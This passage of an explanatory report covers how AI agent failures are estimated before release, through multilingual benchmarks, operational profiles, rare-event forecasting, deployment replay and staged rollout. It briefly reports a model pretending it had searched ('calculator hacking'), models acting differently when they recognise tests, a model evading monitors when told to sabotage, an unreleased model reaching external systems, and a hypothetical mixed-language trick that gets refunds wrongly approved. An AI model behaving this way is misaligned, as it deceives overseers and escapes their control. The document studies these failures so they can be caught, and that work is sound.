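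| The conversation, tools, policies and database | 51% |

The figure for tool descriptions comes from two of the three models, so it is not strictly comparable. In the fully local version, completion ranged from 45 per cent in Thai to 58 per cent in Mandarin.

Newer models do much better. Claude Fable 5 completed between 85 and 99 per cent of tasks in the three parts of the Japanese test. Faulty tests can also exaggerate the gap between languages. When Yano and colleagues ran one model on a machine-translated version of 342 retail trials, faults in the test caused 54 failures, compared with 4 in their carefully adapted version.

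### Safety in other languages and under other laws

A failure of an agent's safeguards could be more dangerous than a failure to find a customer. Evidence is mixed on whether safeguards are weaker outside English. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a joint test of agents by several countries' institutes found safeguards only marginally stronger in English, with a pass rate of about 40 per cent. For some kinds of risk, safeguards did worse in English than in other languages. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, so the model seems to have mattered more than the language. Both results are far below the roughly 99 per cent reached in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversations, though that exercise used different models and topics.

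*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent decline. The study translated the instructions for 805 tasks into eleven languages and left the tools and documents in English. Performance and security both fell, and fell further when a larger share of the input was not in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when users write in less common languages or mix several.

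Laws, like languages, differ between countries. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models from that year ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law, on matters such as data protection and consumer rights. The best model acted lawfully in 55 per cent of runs and the worst in 38 per cent. The study has no equivalent test under American law, so the results don't establish that European rules in particular caused the low scores. Adding the text of the relevant law to the best model's instructions barely changed its score, which suggests that writing a rule into an agent's operating domain may do little to make the agent follow it.

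### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A robotaxi is either in Canberra or outside it, but an AI agent's task can involve several places at once. A German citizen who lives in Tokyo and writes in English to book a hotel in Chicago is connected to three countries, and the agent has to work out whose rules apply. Closing the Korean service would not remove the name-order problem, because some callers in Los Angeles also put the family name first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the extreme case of legal advice, where restrictions on who may give it vary across all 51 US jurisdictions. An agent that sorts legal enquiries could therefore leave its domain when a client mentions that the accident happened in another state.

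The tasks are open-ended as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-driving cars are also agents of a kind, but that agents built on language models differ in having general-purpose abilities. For example, a customer can ask the refund agent to draft a complaint to an insurer, which a robotaxi can't do for a passenger. Removing the agent's tools won't prevent this, because it needs no tool to write text.

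Unlike a kangaroo in front of a self-driving car, some customers will deliberately look for the agent's weaknesses. Suppose the agent approves almost any refund when a request mixes Korean and English. Before release, perhaps one customer in a million would write that way. Once somebody posts the trick online, thousands of people in any country can copy it within a day. The hazard is then no longer local, and the frequency that the company measured in testing is no longer a good guide to how often the failure will occur.

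A robotaxi company can open one city at a time and learn from each, but an AI developer may release a model to thousands of companies at once, each with its own tools and rules, most of which the developer has never seen. If the developer changes the model behind the refund agent, the agent's behaviour may change in all four countries at the same time. Tuan and Sanyal would therefore cancel an agent's certificate whenever its code, its model or the description of its field changes.

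The agent can't stop safely at every point in a task. If it hands an unclear request to a person before doing anything, the customer only has to wait, but if it stops after cancelling the old flight and before booking the new one, the customer may lose both seats. The robotaxi that stopped in a passable lane on Oak Street had a similar problem, but the travel company has an easier remedy because it can write the software so that the agent must secure the new seat before cancelling the old one.

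### What is easier for agents

The travel company can record every message and tool call, while a car's log contains only what its sensors detected. Tuan and Sanyal propose a monitor that reads such a record as it grows. When the agent breaks a rule, the monitor pauses it, reverses the action or calls a person.

Staff can reverse many of an agent's mistakes. If the company holds each refund for a day before paying it, they can cancel a wrong one at no cost. But they can't recover the last seat on a flight once another customer has bought it. The company should therefore require approval for actions that staff can't reverse and give the agent more freedom with the rest.

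Tests are also easy to repeat. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an airline agent with 50 test cases, and scores each by comparing the final bookings database with a fresh copy to which the correct actions have been applied. To pass, the agent must also tell the customer every required fact. A company could run such tests overnight after each change, although estimating very rare failures remains difficult. The score doesn't measure whether the agent followed the airline's policy, so an agent that broke a rule but made the right booking would still pass.

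Most such tests use another language model to play the customer, which adds its own errors. In one set of Japanese retail trials, Yano and colleagues used a model to sort 63 failures by cause. It attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

Even with these flaws, the travel company could find the name-order problem far sooner than the robotaxi company could measure how its cars respond to kangaroos. At the rates Ray and colleagues found, twenty test calls in English would produce about 17 successful lookups, while twenty in Korean would produce between 5 and 11. An employee in Seoul could make those calls in an afternoon. The company might not need the test calls, because callers in Los Angeles who give their family name first have probably been failing the lookup since the service began, and every failure is in the logs.

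## Can rare failures of AI agents be estimated before release?

Twenty test calls can expose a lookup that fails half the time, but they will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests. An agent that handles a million requests a year would still have about ten such failures a year. Developers now have several ways to estimate these rates before release. Most start from a sample of requests, so their accuracy depends on how closely the sample resembles what customers will send.

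### A pass rate depends on the mix of tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's pass rate is the share it completes. The pass rate matches performance in use only if the benchmark contains each type of task in the same proportion as the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks customers bring.

Many safety tests deliberately depart from that profile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 4.3 per cent rate of unauthorised transactions in tests that simulated office work, using the instructions that users get by default. OpenAI made those tests adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so the travel company shouldn't expect the same rate among its own customers.

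Suppose the supplier of the refund agent tests it on 900 booking changes and 100 compensation claims. The agent fails 9 of the changes and 20 of the claims, so its overall pass rate is 97.1 per cent. In the travel company's German business, claims make up 40 per cent of requests.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking changes | 1% | 90% | 60% |
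| Compensation claims | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 2.9% | 8.6% |

The agent fails three times as often in Germany as in the test, although it is no worse at either task. Its overall failure rate is the weighted sum from Popov's driving model, with types of request in place of road conditions. The chance of handling 20 requests in a row without a failure falls from 56 per cent in the test to 17 per cent in Germany.

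### A range instead of a score

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Popov and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile.

They sort tasks into broad domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into narrower types. The assessor supplies the number of passes and attempts for each type, its expected share of use, and a prior belief about the model's reliability in each domain. Few assessors can state that belief exactly, so they may give intervals, such as a reliability of 80 to 90 per cent with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. The software repeats the Bayesian calculation for many priors within those intervals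 and reports the lowest and highest results.

The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A Beta(2, 2) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails, gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14 (0.36). If the assessor allows each of the prior's two numbers to be anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14 (0.29 to 0.43). The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't follow from those priors. More tosses would narrow the range.

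In the experiments, GPT-4o correctly answered 91 per cent of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55 per cent of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent. The researchers then varied the share of exam questions in the assumed use. Weighting the raw scores shows the size of the effect:

| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
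|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

A company that doesn't know its mix of tasks would be safer with Sonnet, even though GPT-4o did slightly better on the yes-or-no questions.

The method was not clearly more accurate than simpler ones. In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a true reliability of 58.6 per cent, every method's central estimate came within two percentage points of the true value. The range is mainly useful for showing how much the estimate depends on the prior.

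Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage data, so they based the operational profile on the sizes of the benchmarks. They also assumed that tasks are independent, with a fresh session for each, and warned against applying the method to agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. The travel company might satisfy the independence assumption by counting each customer's whole request as one task, provided the agent carries nothing over to the next customer.

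A local hazard is also hard to estimate because the estimate for one type of task draws on results from others in the same domain. Suppose results in other languages lead the assessor to expect that 80 per cent of lookups will succeed, and this expectation is given the weight of 30 observations. If 8 of 20 Korean test calls then succeed and that prior stays fixed, the estimate for Korean is (24 + 8)/50, or 64 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the calls worked. Without any Korean calls, it would be 80 per cent. Sharing information makes sense when the languages cause similar problems, but Spanish tests can't reveal a problem with Korean name order.

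### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even within one type of task, a developer can test only a tiny fraction of the queries that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures among far more queries than they test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the ten-thousandth. For each query in a modest sample, the researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability.

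The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, each tenfold increase in queries should raise the top score by about the same amount. The method therefore fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose the travel company measures 1,000 queries. The tenth-worst has a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of causing a wrongful refund, and the worst has a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. A tenfold increase in queries has therefore multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If the line stays straight, the next two tenfold increases give exponents of about −2.67 and −1.78.

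| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one causes a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues also combine the chances of failure across all queries, because many small risks can make one likely even when no single query is dangerous.

Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by repetition would take millions of runs. In most tests, the researchers instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. This takes little computation but misses answers that express the same harmful content in other words. In a smaller trial, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and often found a similar straight line.

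Their main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In the wider test of the single worst query, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Such forecasts can distinguish a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but they can't establish that an agent meets a limit of one in 10,000.

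### When a new country brings new queries

The extrapolation assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not study what happens when it fails.

An estimate based on American requests would fail in Korea if the agent approves almost any refund when a request mixes Korean and English. If one American customer in a million writes that way, a sample of 1,000 American requests will almost certainly contain no example. The ten highest scores in the sample would then come from other problems, perhaps customers who pretend to be lawyers, and a line fitted to those scores would forecast only the risk from those problems.

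In Seoul, one request in 20 might mix the languages. If the agent wrongly pays 90 per cent of those, it will make about 45 wrongful refunds in the first 1,000 requests, whereas the American measurements made even one seem very unlikely. A Good-Turing estimate from the American requests would fail for the same reason.

The forecast could also fail in America once the agent has handled enough requests. Ten million requests would include about ten that mix languages, and the agent would wrongly pay about nine of them. The fitted line does not predict these failures because they have a different cause from the ones used to fit it. The company would do better to collect 1,000 requests in Seoul, where about 50 would mix languages, so that it would not need to extrapolate for this fault.

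Once engineers suspect that a particular request can cause a failure, they can estimate how often it does with importance sampling, as scenario testers do for dangerous situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version for language models. Researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the change.

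For example, suppose the original agent wrongly pays a certain request once in a million attempts, and the altered one does so once in ten. A hundred attempts with the altered agent produce about ten failures. If each failure is 100,000 times as likely with the altered agent as with the original, it counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The ten together count as 1/10,000 of a failure in a hundred attempts, which is a rate of one in a million.

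*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that even smaller rates matter because a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can still produce many failures if more than a billion people run agents continuously. Both methods estimate the chance of failure on a given request, so the company would still need local data on how often customers send that request.

### Replaying real conversations

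A developer that already has millions of users can take test queries from their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for problems such as sexual content or lies about using tools. The share of replies with a problem is the forecast. After release, the researchers measure the same share in real replies and compare it with the forecast.

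They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

| Comparison with what happened after release | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical error across all forecasts | A factor of 1.5 |
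| Direction of change, in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Replay right in 12, deliberately difficult prompts in 7 |
| GPT-5.4: replay against assuming the previous model's rates | Replay better in 11 of 20 categories |
| Same, in categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Replay better in 8 of 11 |
| Largest error for GPT-5.4 | 1.7 per 100,000 forecast, 35.2 observed |

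For GPT-5.4 as a whole, replay therefore did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful for behaviours that did change, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for ChatGPT because its users next month will mostly resemble its users this month, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for a system's first month in Korea.

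The sample also excluded business accounts and traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. If the travel company's agent uses the API, the forecast doesn't cover its customers. Even if it did, it would average over all users, and Popov warns that a fleet's average profile may not apply to any particular vehicle.

The company could run its own replay, using emails and call transcripts from human staff who already serve Korean travellers. The replay should cover more than one season, because requests from a quiet March could leave out the claims that follow a week of snow. In OpenAI's data, the typical category's rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that.

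Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

Simulating deployment can still miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments couldn't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is largely not a problem in vehicle testing.

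Few forecasts have been checked so far. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. It said it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software. Replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5 reproduced the observed rates to within a typical factor of 1.2, but this tests the software, not whether the forecast for a new model is right.

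### Replaying an agent's actions

Replay is harder for agents because their actions have real effects. If the travel company replays old requests with a new agent connected to its real booking system, the agent may cancel real flights, but without that connection the agent can't do its job.

Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judging model then tried to pick the real run from a pair. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

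A convincing simulator could still hide a local hazard. When the refund agent enters a Korean customer's family name as the given name, the real database finds no record. A language model simulating the database might return the booking despite the swapped names, because that seems like a plausible response. The company should therefore run name lookups on a copy of the real database and simulate only what it can't copy.

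OpenAI used replay on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The new model received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

### Releasing in stages

Because forecasts miss things, developers also limit the first release and monitor it. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, then restricted access at first before expanding it within the company. Monitors check every internal run that uses tools and can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI has added a similar system for outside customers. It reports that Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, so a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

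How a company chooses the first users affects what it can learn. Suppose the travel company handles 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them from Korea. The new agent fails on 10 per cent of the Korean requests and 1 per cent of the rest.

| First stage | Failures expected if Korea were like elsewhere | Failures that actually occur, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of all requests, for one day | 50 | About 55 |
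| All Korean requests, for one day | 10 | 100 |

Chance alone could easily turn 50 failures into 55, so the problem would be hard to detect in the random sample. Releasing the agent one country at a time makes it obvious on the first day, and staff can approve each refund during that stage so that mistakes cost little. For a rarer fault, by the rule of three, 3,000 Korean requests without a failure, or three days' worth, would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

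Some harm can occur before release. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

Laws now require developers to report some incidents. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian law covers critical safety incidents, a category meant for catastrophic risks. Failed lookups in Seoul would fall far below that threshold, much as the duck in Austin fell below the threshold for vehicle crashes. The refund agent's supplier would learn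 about the failed lookups only if the travel company told it, and the supplier's other customers could meanwhile start operating in Korea with the same fault.
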